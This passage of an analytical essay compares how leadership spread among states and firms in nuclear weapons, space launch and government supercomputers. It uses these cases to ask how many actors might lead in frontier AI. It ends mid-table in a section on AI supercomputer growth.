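The two practical fissile materials for a bomb are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. Most countries raise the share by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, which separate the slightly lighter atoms from the rest. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and engineers must then extract it from highly radioactive fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear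 sites, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium as its yardstick for one bomb.

Making this material is the hardest step. The United States spent about $2 billion on its wartime bomb project. More than four-fifths of that went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to the laboratory that designed the bombs.

The difficulty of building a bomb has clearly kept some countries out. Libya bought centrifuge parts from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, but never got a working plant. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* found, using new data on sensitive nuclear transfers, that states that received such help were more likely to get nuclear weapons. But difficulty can't explain why Canada, Sweden, West Germany and Japan never built a bomb, and countries like these made up much of the gap between the forecasts and the actual number of nuclear states.

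Cost is an even weaker explanation for the small number of nuclear states. North Korea is one of the world's poorest countries, and has built about 60 warheads. Cost does help explain why only two states have thousands of warheads. A large arsenal also needs missiles, submarines and bombers, which strain even the American budget. Kristensen and Korda report that the next American land-based missile, Sentinel, will cost about 81% more than planned and arrive at least four years late.

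### Why most capable states decided against it

Singh and Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) found that states were more likely to move towards nuclear weapons if they faced outside threats and had no security guarantee from a great power. Economic development and having few ties to the world economy were also strongly associated with proliferation. The paper divides the path to the bomb into three stages, from first exploring the idea to having a weapon. It uses hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state that hasn't yet taken a step will take it in a given year. In an invented example, about 45% of states with a 2% chance each year would take the step within 30 years, but only 26% would if an alliance cut the chance to 1%.

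Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, treated starting a weapons programme and getting a weapon as separate steps. They also measured each country's ability to make a bomb. Security concerns and technology helped explain which states started a programme. Security concerns, economic capacity and domestic politics helped explain which states ended up with weapons.

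Both studies support the view that McNamara's ratings of motivation deserved more attention than the list of capable countries. But their evidence is weak, because only ten states have ever built a bomb and the programmes were secret. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, point out that the start and end dates of programmes are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether other plausible dates would change their results. The political scientist Mark Bell later found that the usual variables did poorly at predicting cases not used to fit the models, and that none consistently explained proliferation.

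The histories of individual countries also suggest that alliances matter. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and dropped it after Washington threatened to end the alliance. Monteiro and Debs, in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it faces a grave threat without reliable protection from an ally, and no stronger enemy can easily stop it first. Their argument may also explain why France built nuclear weapons despite belonging to NATO, since it doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris.

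Other states had little to gain from a bomb. The United States already deterred Canada's enemies at least as well as a Canadian bomb could have. Sweden, which wasn't in an alliance, studied nuclear weapons seriously before giving up the idea in the 1960s. Lack of desire is probably the largest reason so few rich countries have nuclear weapons, and American protection is a large part of why they didn't want them.

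### The treaty and the inspectors

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promises not to get nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections. Four states have built their first bomb since then. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons, and North Korea first tested a bomb three years after announcing that it was leaving.

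That is an impressive record, but it doesn't show how much the treaty achieved. Jo and Gartzke found that members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty hadn't deterred proliferation worldwide. States that don't want a bomb lose little by signing, so members might have gone without one anyway. The think tank CSIS considers this kind of problem more fundamental than the small number of cases, because more data wouldn't remove it. Canada and several other capable countries had also decided against building weapons years before the treaty existed, which is a reason not to give it most of the credit.

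Inspections are more clearly useful, because they make secret work riskier and give neighbours some reassurance. But they aren't foolproof, since Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member of the IAEA. The agency also helps members with civilian nuclear technology, and Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) cite research finding that this assistance makes proliferation more likely.

### What the wars on Iran changed

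Governments have also used sanctions, sabotage and bombing against states working towards nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The Syrian programme ended, but Iraq responded with a larger and more secret effort, which stopped only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

Iran is the largest test so far of whether force can prevent proliferation. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025, and the IAEA hasn't been able to visit the key ones since (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). A second war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites were hit again. In June, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would resume under an interim deal between the United States and Iran (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). But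 in September Iran rejected routine inspections, saying they couldn't be carried out while it was under attack (Press TV, from Iran's state broadcaster, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). In late October Grossi was still asking for access.

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, dating from the first day of the 2025 war, was 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. The agency can no longer establish how much there is or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). With further enrichment, that uranium would be enough for about ten bombs. About 99% of the separation work is already done, because the early stages take most of the effort.

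The wars haven't changed the number of nuclear-armed states, which is still nine. They damaged the plants Iran would need to make a bomb, which probably delayed any bomb, but they also left inspectors unable to tell whether Iran is building one. Other governments may conclude that Iran was attacked because it had no bomb, since North Korea has one and hasn't been attacked. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, warns that influential people, including some world leaders, now promote nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

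The other barriers have also weakened. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) identified three that the United States had built with its partners: treaties, security commitments to allies, and penalties for states caught trying to get a bomb. In May 2026, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row, and several European governments are discussing French or British nuclear protection to supplement America's. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Michael O'Hanlon and Bruce Riedel of Brookings suggested that Kennedy's forecast might prove "premature, not wrong". An article on History News Network replied that the risk of a wave of new nuclear states was lower than many people believed. The record of earlier alarms supports that reply, but those alarms came when American guarantees looked more dependable.

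### If governments decide who may build frontier AI

Nuclear weapons are a good guide to a future in which governments treat the most capable AI models as weapons. Governments might license a few labs, ban the rest and press other countries to stay out. The number of leaders would depend more on politics than on revenue. The nuclear precedent suggests two states far ahead of the others, with allies that accept protection, or access to a leader's models, instead of building their own.

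Each state might still have more than one lab, because a government that controls a technology completely may want two teams working on it. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with the original one at Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union did much the same a few years later.

The comparison also fails because a state that has built a nuclear bomb stays a nuclear power without building a better one, whereas an AI lab that stops improving its models drops out of the leading group within months. North Korea's arsenal deters attack even though American warheads are far more advanced. If we instead count every lab that has passed a fixed threshold in AI, the number grows much faster than the number of nuclear powers did. Sixteen labs had passed GPT-4 within 20 months of its release, but the United States was still the only nuclear power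 20 months after the first nuclear test.

Nuclear weapons also earn no revenue, so taxpayers cover the whole cost and a country without them loses no customers. Frontier AI has paying customers, and governments want it for economic growth as well as defence. The number of nuclear states stayed low largely because many capable countries didn't want a bomb. That reluctance is mostly absent in AI, so governments trying to limit its spread would have to rely much more on guarantees, inspections and force.

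### Are advanced chips the fissile material of AI?

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. They are physical objects, a frontier lab needs huge numbers of them, and the data centres that hold them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Their supply is even more concentrated than uranium's, since many countries mine uranium while one company makes most of the best chips. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a country that lost access to new ones would fall steadily behind, whereas a country that already has plutonium can keep its bombs because plutonium lasts for thousands of years.

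The comparison with AI is much weaker when it comes to how much of the key ingredient a builder needs. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the IAEA still uses 8 kg as its rough estimate of what a bomb requires. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance keeps halving every eight months, a lab could match today's best model in four years with 1/64 of the computing power. Inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, or accept that more and more people could build a model that was once at the frontier.

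Inspectors also benefit from a physical difference between civilian and military uranium. Fuel for ordinary reactors is usually no more than 5% uranium-235 and can't explode like a bomb, so a plant enriching uranium to 90% is a warning sign. AI chips offer no such sign, because the same chips can run a model for customers or train a new one, and someone counting them from outside can't tell which they are doing. A lab can also rent chips in another country over the internet, whereas a state that wants a bomb must physically possess the fissile material. A thief needs only a copy of the file to have a trained model, while someone who steals a bomb design still has to make the fissile material.

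The results so far fit these differences. Control of fissile material has helped keep some determined governments from getting a bomb for decades. American chip restrictions have left China's best public model about three months behind. Chinese labs can still get many chips, so this gap isn't a fair test of what strict controls could do. But it suggests that chip controls affect AI more like cost affects nuclear arsenals than like fissile material controls do. They can limit who has the most computing power without stopping others from building a capable model.

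## Space launch: from two superpowers to one dominant company

Space launch began as a by-product of nuclear weapons. A version of a Soviet nuclear missile put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957, and the United States followed less than four months later with a modified missile of its own. Other states then learned to reach orbit at about the same pace as states acquired nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of SpaceX, an American company that carried about four-fifths of the mass launched into orbit worldwide in 2025.

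### From two launching states to twelve

The OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026) lists 12 states that have put an object in orbit.

| Period | States that had reached orbit by the end | Who did most of the launching |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1964 | 2 (Soviet Union, United States) | Both |
| 1965–1980 | 7 (adding France, Japan, China, Britain, India) | Still the two superpowers |
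| 1981–2012 | 10 (adding Israel, Iran, North Korea) | Several governments; Ariane and Proton led the commercial market |
| 2013–2026 | 12 (adding New Zealand, South Korea) | By the end, SpaceX, followed by China |

The median follow time is 23 years, almost the same as for nuclear weapons, and again many governments waited a long time before they tried. The count of 12 also includes two marginal cases. Britain reached orbit once, in 1971, and ended its programme that year. New Zealand is on the list because Rocket Lab, a company headquartered in the United States, launches from there. Without those two, ten states have their own rockets, if France's share in the European programme counts.

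Governments wanted their own rockets to launch spy satellites, to gain prestige, and to avoid relying on a foreign supplier that might refuse to launch for them. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch two French-German communications satellites only if their owners didn't use them commercially. European governments responded by paying for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

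Launch became a business in the 1980s. Arianespace, founded in 1980, sold flights on Ariane to satellite operators around the world. NASA had planned for the Space Shuttle to carry most American satellites, but after the Challenger disaster in 1986 the US government stopped using it for commercial satellites, and many customers went to Ariane. Russia began selling launches on its Proton rocket in the 1990s through a joint venture with the American company Lockheed. From then until about 2013, Ariane and Proton carried most large commercial satellites, and American, Ukrainian and Chinese rockets carried much of the rest. The market was an oligopoly, and nearly every seller had government backing.

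SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, was still one competitor among several in 2021. In the third quarter of that year, the Chinese state company CASC carried 45 tonnes on 15 launches, SpaceX carried 33 tonnes on three, and Arianespace carried 26 tonnes on five, according to Payload's *Orbital Launches in Q3, by the Numbers*. That was a slow quarter for SpaceX, which had launched 25 times in 2020. But by the second quarter of 2022, SpaceX was carrying about twice as much as everyone else combined (Payload, 2022).

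### How large is SpaceX's lead?

SpaceX's lead looks very different when measured by number of launches than by payload mass. The table uses 2025 figures from the research firm BryceTech, taken from its *Global Orbital Space Launches* and Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026).

| Provider | Launches in 2025 | Share of launches | Share of mass |
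|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 165 | 51% | 82% |
| CASC (China) | 68 | 21% | About 10% |
| Rocket Lab | 18 | 6% | Under 1% |
| Roscosmos (Russia) | 17 | 5% | 2–3% |
| All others | 57 | 18% | About 5% |

Rocket Lab launched slightly more often than Russia, but its Electron rocket lifts only about 300 kg, whereas SpaceX's Falcon 9 can lift around 17 tonnes and still land its first stage. By number of launches, SpaceX is a large company with a strong Chinese rival, but by payload mass it is close to a monopoly.

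The difference has continued in 2026. SpaceX made 78 of the world's 153 launches in the first half of the year, again 51%, and carried 76% of the mass. Its share of mass fell from 86% in the first quarter to 67% in the second, by BryceTech's figures, but one quarter is not enough to show a trend. *Satellite statistics*, from the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's website Jonathan's Space Pages, counts by country and covers roughly the first nine months. American rockets made 121 of 226 launch attempts, or 54%, and carried 85% of the payload mass, compared with 10% for China, 3% for Russia and less than 1% for Europe.

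However, most of what SpaceX launches is its own. The Primer Desk, an investment site that cites SpaceX's quarterly filing, reports 17 customer launches and 61 internal ones for the first half of 2026. They carried 132 tonnes for customers and 908 tonnes for SpaceX. Without those 908 tonnes, SpaceX's share of the world's mass to orbit falls from 76% to about 28%. That is still a large share for one company, especially since many of the other satellites could only have flown on a national rocket.

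SpaceX's prices are better evidence of how little competition it faces. The list price of a Falcon 9 launch rose from $67 million in 2022 to $74 million in 2026, while each launch costs the company about $15 million, according to Developments Today's *SpaceX Launches 29 More Starlink Satellites as Falcon 9 Prices Climb* (2026). If that rough outside estimate of the cost is right, SpaceX charges about five times its unit cost, whereas two equal firms under Cournot competition would charge twice theirs. The consultancy Analysys Mason (2026) adds that demand for launches far exceeds supply, which also keeps prices high and lets more expensive rivals find customers.

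### What SpaceX changed

A rocket's first stage, or booster, is its largest and most expensive part. It powers the first few minutes of flight, and until 2015 every company let it fall into the sea or crash on land after launching a satellite. SpaceX's boosters turn around after separating from the upper stage, fire some of their engines to slow down, steer through the atmosphere with small fins and fire again just before landing on a ship or a pad.

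Reuse saves the cost of building a new booster but adds other costs. Engineers have to inspect and repair the booster after each flight. The fuel and legs it needs for landing also take up weight that could have gone to satellites. If a booster costs B to build and r to refurbish, and it flies n times, the first-stage cost per flight is

B/n + r × (n − 1)/n

SpaceX doesn't publish these costs, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a booster costs $30 million to build and $3 million to refurbish, and the rest of the launch (the upper stage, fuel and staff) costs $15 million. The rocket lifts 20 tonnes if the company throws the booster away, but only 15 if the booster has to save fuel for landing.

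| Flights per booster | First-stage cost per flight | First-stage cost per tonne | Total cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown away | $30m | $1.50m | $2.25m |
| 1 (lands but never flies again) | $30m | $2.00m | $3.00m |
| 2 | $16.5m | $1.10m | $2.10m |
| 5 | $8.4m | $0.56m | $1.56m |
| 10 | $5.7m | $0.38m | $1.38m |
| 30 | $3.9m | $0.26m | $1.26m |

Reuse is slightly cheaper by the second flight. If landing reduced the payload by 40% instead of 25%, the booster would have to fly three times to break even. Going from 10 flights to 30 lowers the total by less than a tenth, because the upper stage still burns up every time. One Falcon 9 booster had flown 34 times by March 2026, according to the investor newsletter longyield, so SpaceX has little left to gain from flying each booster more often. Its new rocket, Starship, is meant to reuse the upper stage as well.

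The table leaves out the fixed costs of reuse, which are the reason a company needs many launches. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a booster that can land, about what Musk has said SpaceX spent, and spreads that over ten years. If landing ships and recovery crews cost another $50 million a year, its fixed costs total $150 million a year. With ten flights per booster, reuse saves $0.87 million per tonne, or about $13 million per launch, so the company needs about 12 launches a year to break even. It would save about $2 billion a year at SpaceX's 2025 rate of 165 launches, but at six launches a year it would lose money on reuse no matter how many times each booster flew.

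These numbers help explain why established launch companies were slow to copy SpaceX. United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture between Boeing and Lockheed Martin, flew six times in 2025, according to Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped 25% In 2025* (2026). In 2020 its chief executive, Tory Bruno, said a booster would have to average about ten flights for reuse to pay off, while Musk said two or three, and each could have been right about his own company.

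Low demand also makes it hard to keep a factory busy building reusable rockets. Alain Charmeau, then head of the company that builds Ariane, told *Der Spiegel* in 2018 that if Europe had ten launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, it would build exactly one rocket a year, and he couldn't send his workers home until the next one. A factory that builds so few rockets would also lose much of the benefit of the learning curve, as Lockheed did with its airliner.

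### Where the launches came from

SpaceX needed customers before it had a cheap rocket, and NASA was the most important early one. The agency was about to retire the Shuttle and wanted private companies to take cargo to the International Space Station. It first gave SpaceX a contract in 2006, according to the research firm Sacra, and paid fixed amounts as the company met agreed targets. SpaceX nearly ran out of money in 2008, after its first three rockets failed. The fourth reached orbit that September, and in December NASA ordered 12 cargo flights for $1.6 billion on Falcon 9, a rocket that had not yet flown.

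SpaceX did better than other companies that received government contracts, and NASA's money doesn't explain why. Sacra attributes much of SpaceX's advantage to building about 70% of Falcon 9 itself and using ordinary commercial parts where they were good enough, such as a $5,000 radio in place of a $100,000 one. ULA depended on more than 1,200 subcontractors, and its government launches could cost over $400 million each.

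NASA also tried to avoid depending on one company, but paying for a second supplier did not get it one that worked. In 2014 it hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts, and gave Boeing the larger contract. Boeing's capsule ran into serious problems, and in November 2025 NASA cut its order with Boeing from six missions to four. SpaceX flew all five American cargo and crew missions to the space station in 2025, as well as 11 of the 12 larger national security launches, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

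Reusable boosters let SpaceX launch far more than its customers wanted. It therefore created its own demand with Starlink, a satellite internet service, and began launching Starlink satellites in large numbers in 2019. By longyield's count, 123 of SpaceX's 165 launches in 2025 were for Starlink. The other 42 were fewer than CASC's total for the year.

Starlink funds SpaceX's rockets as well as using them. It earned $11.4 billion in 2025, compared with $4 billion from launches and NASA crew services, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). SpaceX spent $3 billion that year developing Starship. That expense would have been hard to justify on launch revenue alone, since the OECD puts the world launch market at only $12–16 billion.

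Rival satellite networks have to pay more to reach orbit than Starlink, which SpaceX owns. Starlink's 123 launches cost SpaceX an estimated total of less than $2 billion, but an outside customer would have paid about $9 billion at list price. Even Amazon, whose satellites compete with Starlink, has bought launches from SpaceX because other companies couldn't supply enough.

SpaceX's share of mass to orbit fell from 82% in 2025 to 76% in the first half of 2026, but Starship may widen the company's lead. By October 2026, Starship had begun to deploy a larger type of Starlink satellite (Boucher, 2026). Musk predicted in 2025 that SpaceX's share would exceed 95% once Starship was flying often, and might reach 98% in 2027 (Asianet Newsable, 2025).

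### Ten years until another company landed a booster

SpaceX first landed a booster after an orbital launch on December 21, 2015. Jeff Bezos's company, Blue Origin, was the next to do so, nine years and 11 months later, when its New Glenn booster landed on a ship on November 13, 2025. Blue Origin had landed a smaller rocket a month before SpaceX's first success, but that rocket only went up to the edge of space and back. A booster used in an orbital launch moves much faster and is harder to recover.

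China took about eight months longer. Several Chinese attempts to recover a booster failed in the months before July 2026, according to Scripps News' *China advances reusable rocket program with successful booster recovery* (2026). On its first flight, on July 10, a Long March 10B built by the CASC group sent a satellite to orbit, and a net on a ship caught the booster. China planned to fly the same booster again by the end of the year, according to Wall's *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time* (2026).

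The private Chinese company LandSpace landed the booster of its Zhuque-3 rocket on legs in Gansu Province on August 19. Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026) called the flight "a complete success". Space Daily's *China’s LandSpace stuck the landing on 19 August* (2026) reports that the booster later fell over after a fire apparently weakened one of its legs. At least five other Chinese rockets could soon be reusable, according to Ars Technica's *China recovered its first reusable rocket and showed a new way* (2026).

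A company that has landed a booster may still be years away from offering cheap launches. After its first landing, SpaceX took another 15 months to refly a booster and several years to do so routinely. By early 2026 it had recovered Falcon 9 boosters more than 600 times. Blue Origin's New Glenn flew twice in 2025. Analysys Mason describes the loss of a customer's satellite as a setback for Blue Origin, and considers that customer's hopes of a New Glenn launch about every 30 days unrealistic. Nobody has yet matched SpaceX's launch rate and cost.

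China also divides its launches among many designs. Aviation Week reports that ten Chinese organisations flew 25 types of rocket in 2025. Each type averaged fewer than four flights, while SpaceX flew one type 165 times. Having many designs gives China more chances to find a good one, but makes it harder for any one rocket to launch often enough for reuse to save money.

Part of the ten-year delay was by choice. Europe committed to Ariane 6 in December 2014, and ULA announced Vulcan in April 2015. Neither rocket was designed to land its booster, and both were years from flying when SpaceX showed that landing worked. Switching to reusable boosters would have meant discarding much of that work for a method that made sense only with more launches than either had. Blue Origin's slowness suggests that the engineering was also hard, because the company had plenty of money and started early.

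### Why twelve states didn't prevent one company's dominance

The number of states that can reach orbit has never been higher, yet launch is more concentrated in one company than at any time since private firms began to sell it. Both can be true because SpaceX's progress doesn't stop older launch methods from working. A country with a rocket that flies twice a year can still put up its own spy satellites. But that rocket looks very expensive next to SpaceX's, so customers who are free to choose go elsewhere.

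Many customers can't choose their rocket freely. The OECD notes that governments often require national satellites to fly on national rockets, for strategic or industrial reasons. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended European launches on Soyuz rockets, and the last Ariane 5 flew in 2023, a year before Ariane 6 was ready. Europe was left without a rocket of its own and had to pay SpaceX to launch satellites for Galileo, its navigation system. European governments agreed in 2023 to subsidise Ariane 6 with up to €340 million a year rather than rely on SpaceX permanently.

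The number of leaders therefore depends heavily on the definition of leadership. Twelve states have reached orbit, and ten have their own rockets. Two countries, the United States and China, have recovered an orbital booster. SpaceX is the sole leader in launching large amounts cheaply. CASC made 68 launches in 2025, slightly more than SpaceX's 61 in 2022, so it is about three years behind SpaceX in launches and further behind in mass.

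### Could one AI lab pull away as SpaceX did?

SpaceX used cheap launches to build Starlink, then used Starlink's revenue and launches to improve its rockets. AI labs have a similar feedback loop when they use their models to build the next ones. In both cases, the company benefits from its own product earlier or more cheaply than its rivals do. Outsiders who look only at sales may underestimate this advantage, since SpaceX doesn't sell most of its launches and a lab can keep its best model for its own researchers.

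The history of space launch also shows that a field with several competitors may not stay that way. Ariane, Proton and the American rockets shared the market for decades, until a change of method made most of them uncompetitive. A lab that found a much better way to do AI research could similarly overtake today's leaders.

To dominate AI as SpaceX dominates launch, a company would have to keep its method to itself for long enough, and AI methods have so far been copied much faster than SpaceX's. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released one with similar scores in mathematics and programming. Rocket companies could watch SpaceX's landings on video and still needed ten years to copy them. A rocket engineer may wait months for the next test and lose the whole vehicle if it fails,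 whereas an AI lab can run many small experiments in a week. If AI-assisted research let a leader improve faster than its rivals could copy, a few months might be enough to pull away, but SpaceX's success doesn't show that this will happen, because SpaceX had ten years.

Low demand also held back SpaceX's rivals, because a company with six launches a year had no good reason to invest in reuse. It doesn't hold back AI labs in the same way. A better training method is worth having even for a lab with few customers, because it reduces the cost of the next model.

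Governments are also less certain to keep funding national AI labs than national rockets. Many pay for a rocket whatever it costs, because otherwise they would have to ask another country for permission to launch. If a government only wants AI that no foreign company can switch off, it can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers for a small fraction of what a frontier lab spends. It would need its own lab only if being several months behind the frontier were unacceptable, as it might be for cyber defence. The number of states with rockets is therefore a poor guide to how many will fund a frontier lab.

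## National supercomputers: leadership that money can buy

Governments have also paid for most of the world's fastest scientific computers, which forecast weather, model new materials and simulate nuclear explosions. These machines resemble frontier AI more closely than rockets do, because training a large model also takes tens of thousands of processors working on one problem. Only the United States, Japan and China have had the fastest one since 1993, but the lead has passed between them 14 times. A state that fell behind could usually return to the front within a few years by paying for a new machine.

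### What the TOP500 measures

The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest computers whose owners choose to enter. The list began in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Germany, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The organisers have published a new list every June and November since.

Each owner runs Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of linear equations. Solving n equations with n unknowns takes about (2/3) × n³ operations, so

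speed = (2/3) × n³ / time taken

Solving 25 million equations requires about 10²² operations, which would take the current leader around 80 minutes. The list gives speeds in petaflops (10¹⁵ operations per second) or exaflops (1,000 petaflops).

Linpack divides easily among processors, so a buyer who can afford twice as many gets nearly twice the score. Many scientific programs spend more time moving data and run much more slowly. On a second test that imitates them, the current leader reaches 22 petaflops, or 1% of its Linpack speed.

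The list is a worse guide to AI. Linpack needs 64-bit numbers, whereas AI models mostly use 16-bit or shorter ones, which some chips handle far faster. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku, for example, have similar Linpack scores, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025).

### How the lead changed hands

This table covers most of the leaders since 2002. The costs are rough, and the Japanese ones include a lot of development work.

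| Machine | Country | First led | Petaflops at the time | Cost | Lists in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator | Japan | June 2002 | 0.036 | $400–500m | 5 |
| Tianhe-1A | China | November 2010 | 2.6 | $88m | 1 |
| K | Japan | June 2011 | 8.2 | Over $1bn | 2 |
| Tianhe-2 | China | June 2013 | 34 | $390m | 6 |
| TaihuLight | China | June 2016 | 93 | $270m | 4 |
| Summit | United States | June 2018 | 122 | $200m | 4 |
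| Fugaku | Japan | June 2020 | 416 | About $1bn | 4 |
| Frontier | United States | June 2022 | 1,102 | $600m | 5 |
| El Capitan | United States | November 2024 | 1,742 | $600m | 3 |
| LineShine | China | June 2026 | 2,198 | Unknown | 2 so far |

The Japanese company NEC built the Earth Simulator to model the climate. It was about five times as fast as the American machine it displaced as the world's fastest, which alarmed American officials and researchers. IBM's BlueGene/L, built for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, regained first place for the United States in November 2004, less than two and a half years later.

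Tianhe-1A, the first Chinese supercomputer to lead the world, was cheap because its builders bought the processors from Intel and Nvidia and concentrated on the network connecting them. Japan's K computer overtook it seven months later at more than ten times the cost. Much of the difference came from Fujitsu designing K's processors itself instead of buying them.

Over all 68 lists, the United States has been first 38 times, Japan 17 and China 13. No machine has held first place for longer than three and a half years.

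### Why a state could buy its way back

Most governments on the list didn't need to know how to build a supercomputer, because the companies that design the chips and assemble the systems have the hardest knowledge and will sell to almost any approved customer. On the June 2026 list, the American company HPE supplied six of the ten fastest machines, and four of the ten used AMD processors. The Italian oil company Eni bought one of those machines, HPC7, which is the sixth fastest in the world. It has the same architecture as El Capitan and about a third of its speed. In November, South Korea's national computing institute entered the list at number 12 with an HPE system that uses Nvidia chips.

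The leader's advantage also faded quickly. Between 1993 and 2022, the top speed grew about 1.8-fold a year, so a machine twice as fast as any other would be matched within 14 months. Roadrunner, the American machine that led in 2008, used so much electricity for its speed that its owners switched it off in 2013. A country that skipped one generation lost very little, because its rivals would have to replace their machines anyway.

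Buying from a vendor has its own risks. In 2015 the United States ordered the Aurora supercomputer from Intel, for delivery in 2018. Intel then cancelled the chip planned for Aurora, which didn't pass one exaflop until 2024.

The pace has slowed a lot. The top speed only doubled between June 2022 and June 2026, and the latest list has just 27 new machines, the fewest ever.

### The November 2026 list and the missing Chinese machines

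The ten fastest machines are the same as in June, according to TOP500 (2026).

| Rank | Machine | Country | Petaflops | Designer of the main processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 2,198 | Chinese, not named |
| 2 | El Capitan | United States | 1,809 | AMD |
| 3 | Frontier | United States | 1,353 | AMD |
| 4 | Aurora | United States | 1,012 | Intel |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1,000 | Nvidia |
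| 6 | HPC7 (Eni) | Italy | 572 | AMD |
| 7 | Eagle (Microsoft) | United States | 561 | Intel and Nvidia |
| 8 | HPC6 (Eni) | Italy | 478 | AMD |
| 9 | Fugaku | Japan | 442 | Fujitsu |
| 10 | Alps | Switzerland | 435 | Nvidia |

Three countries are leaders if that means having an exaflop machine, but only two are if the country must also use its own processors, because Germany's machine depends on Nvidia. Eight of the ten machines run on American chips.

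These counts leave out Chinese machines that nobody submitted to the list. China had more than 200 systems on the list in 2019. It had 46 in June 2025 and now has 18, the seventh most of any country or region, compared with 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Old machines drop off as faster ones arrive, and China has added few new ones.

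Sources disagree about when China stopped submitting its best systems. Jon Peddie Research (2026) dates China's last Linpack result before LineShine to 2019, Pilz and colleagues say that Chinese owners stopped reporting in 2022, and TechSpot (2026) gives 2023. China probably stopped because a high ranking draws attention to a machine's chips and suppliers, and the American government can then sanction those suppliers.

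On the official list, China reached an exaflop four years after the American machine Frontier. But a Chinese machine called Sunway OceanLight was running in 2021, and outside experts have reported that it passed an exaflop that year. If so, China got there before the United States.

### What export controls changed

In 2015, the United States blocked exports to four Chinese centres linked to Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors and was then the world's fastest computer. The American government said the centres were involved in nuclear weapons work. China could no longer buy faster Intel chips to upgrade the machine, so its engineers developed a replacement for the Intel accelerators. The upgraded Tianhe-2 appeared on the TOP500 list in 2018.

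By then TaihuLight had taken first place with Chinese processors, little more than a year after the ban and too soon for the ban to have caused it. Processors from the same family had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011, so China had been preparing for years to do without American chips.

The controls later became much broader. In 2021 the United States blacklisted the Shenzhen centre that now houses LineShine, and in 2022 it restricted foreign-made chips for large Chinese supercomputers. Development of LineShine's hardware started in 2023, according to Dongarra (2026), who helps compile the TOP500. Lockwood (2026) reports in *ISC'26 recap* that the machine came online at the end of 2025 and that its network is also Chinese-made.

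Nobody has publicly identified who designed or made LineShine's processors. Tom's Hardware considers SMIC's 7 nm-class process the obvious candidate but notes that this is unconfirmed. LineShine does about 15% less work per unit of electricity than El Capitan, a modest penalty for using Chinese parts.

Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), a commentary from Chinese state media, argues that sanctions became a "catalyst for innovation". They didn't stop China from building LineShine, the world's fastest machine on Linpack. But LineShine needs only about 45,000 processors, and a chipmaker with low yields can fill an order of that size if the government accepts the price. Chinese AI companies face the different problem of obtaining a million or more AI chips.

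LineShine isn't the fastest machine for AI either, as experts told Reuters (The Express Tribune, 2026). It came fourth on a TOP500 test that allows lower-precision arithmetic, with less than half of El Capitan's score.

### How companies overtook governments

Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI and other institutions tried to measure the machines that the TOP500 list misses. Companies rarely enter their AI clusters, because running the Linpack benchmark takes time away from paying work and an entry would show competitors what hardware they own. The researchers searched the web for announcements in 12-day windows, used a language model to extract names and chip counts, and checked each candidate by hand.

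"Trends in AI Supercomputers" counts a machine as an AI supercomputer if it used AI chips and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the best one at the time. Its dataset covers about 500 such machines from 2019 to early 2025. It estimates growth rates from the 57 that were among the world's top ten when they opened.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
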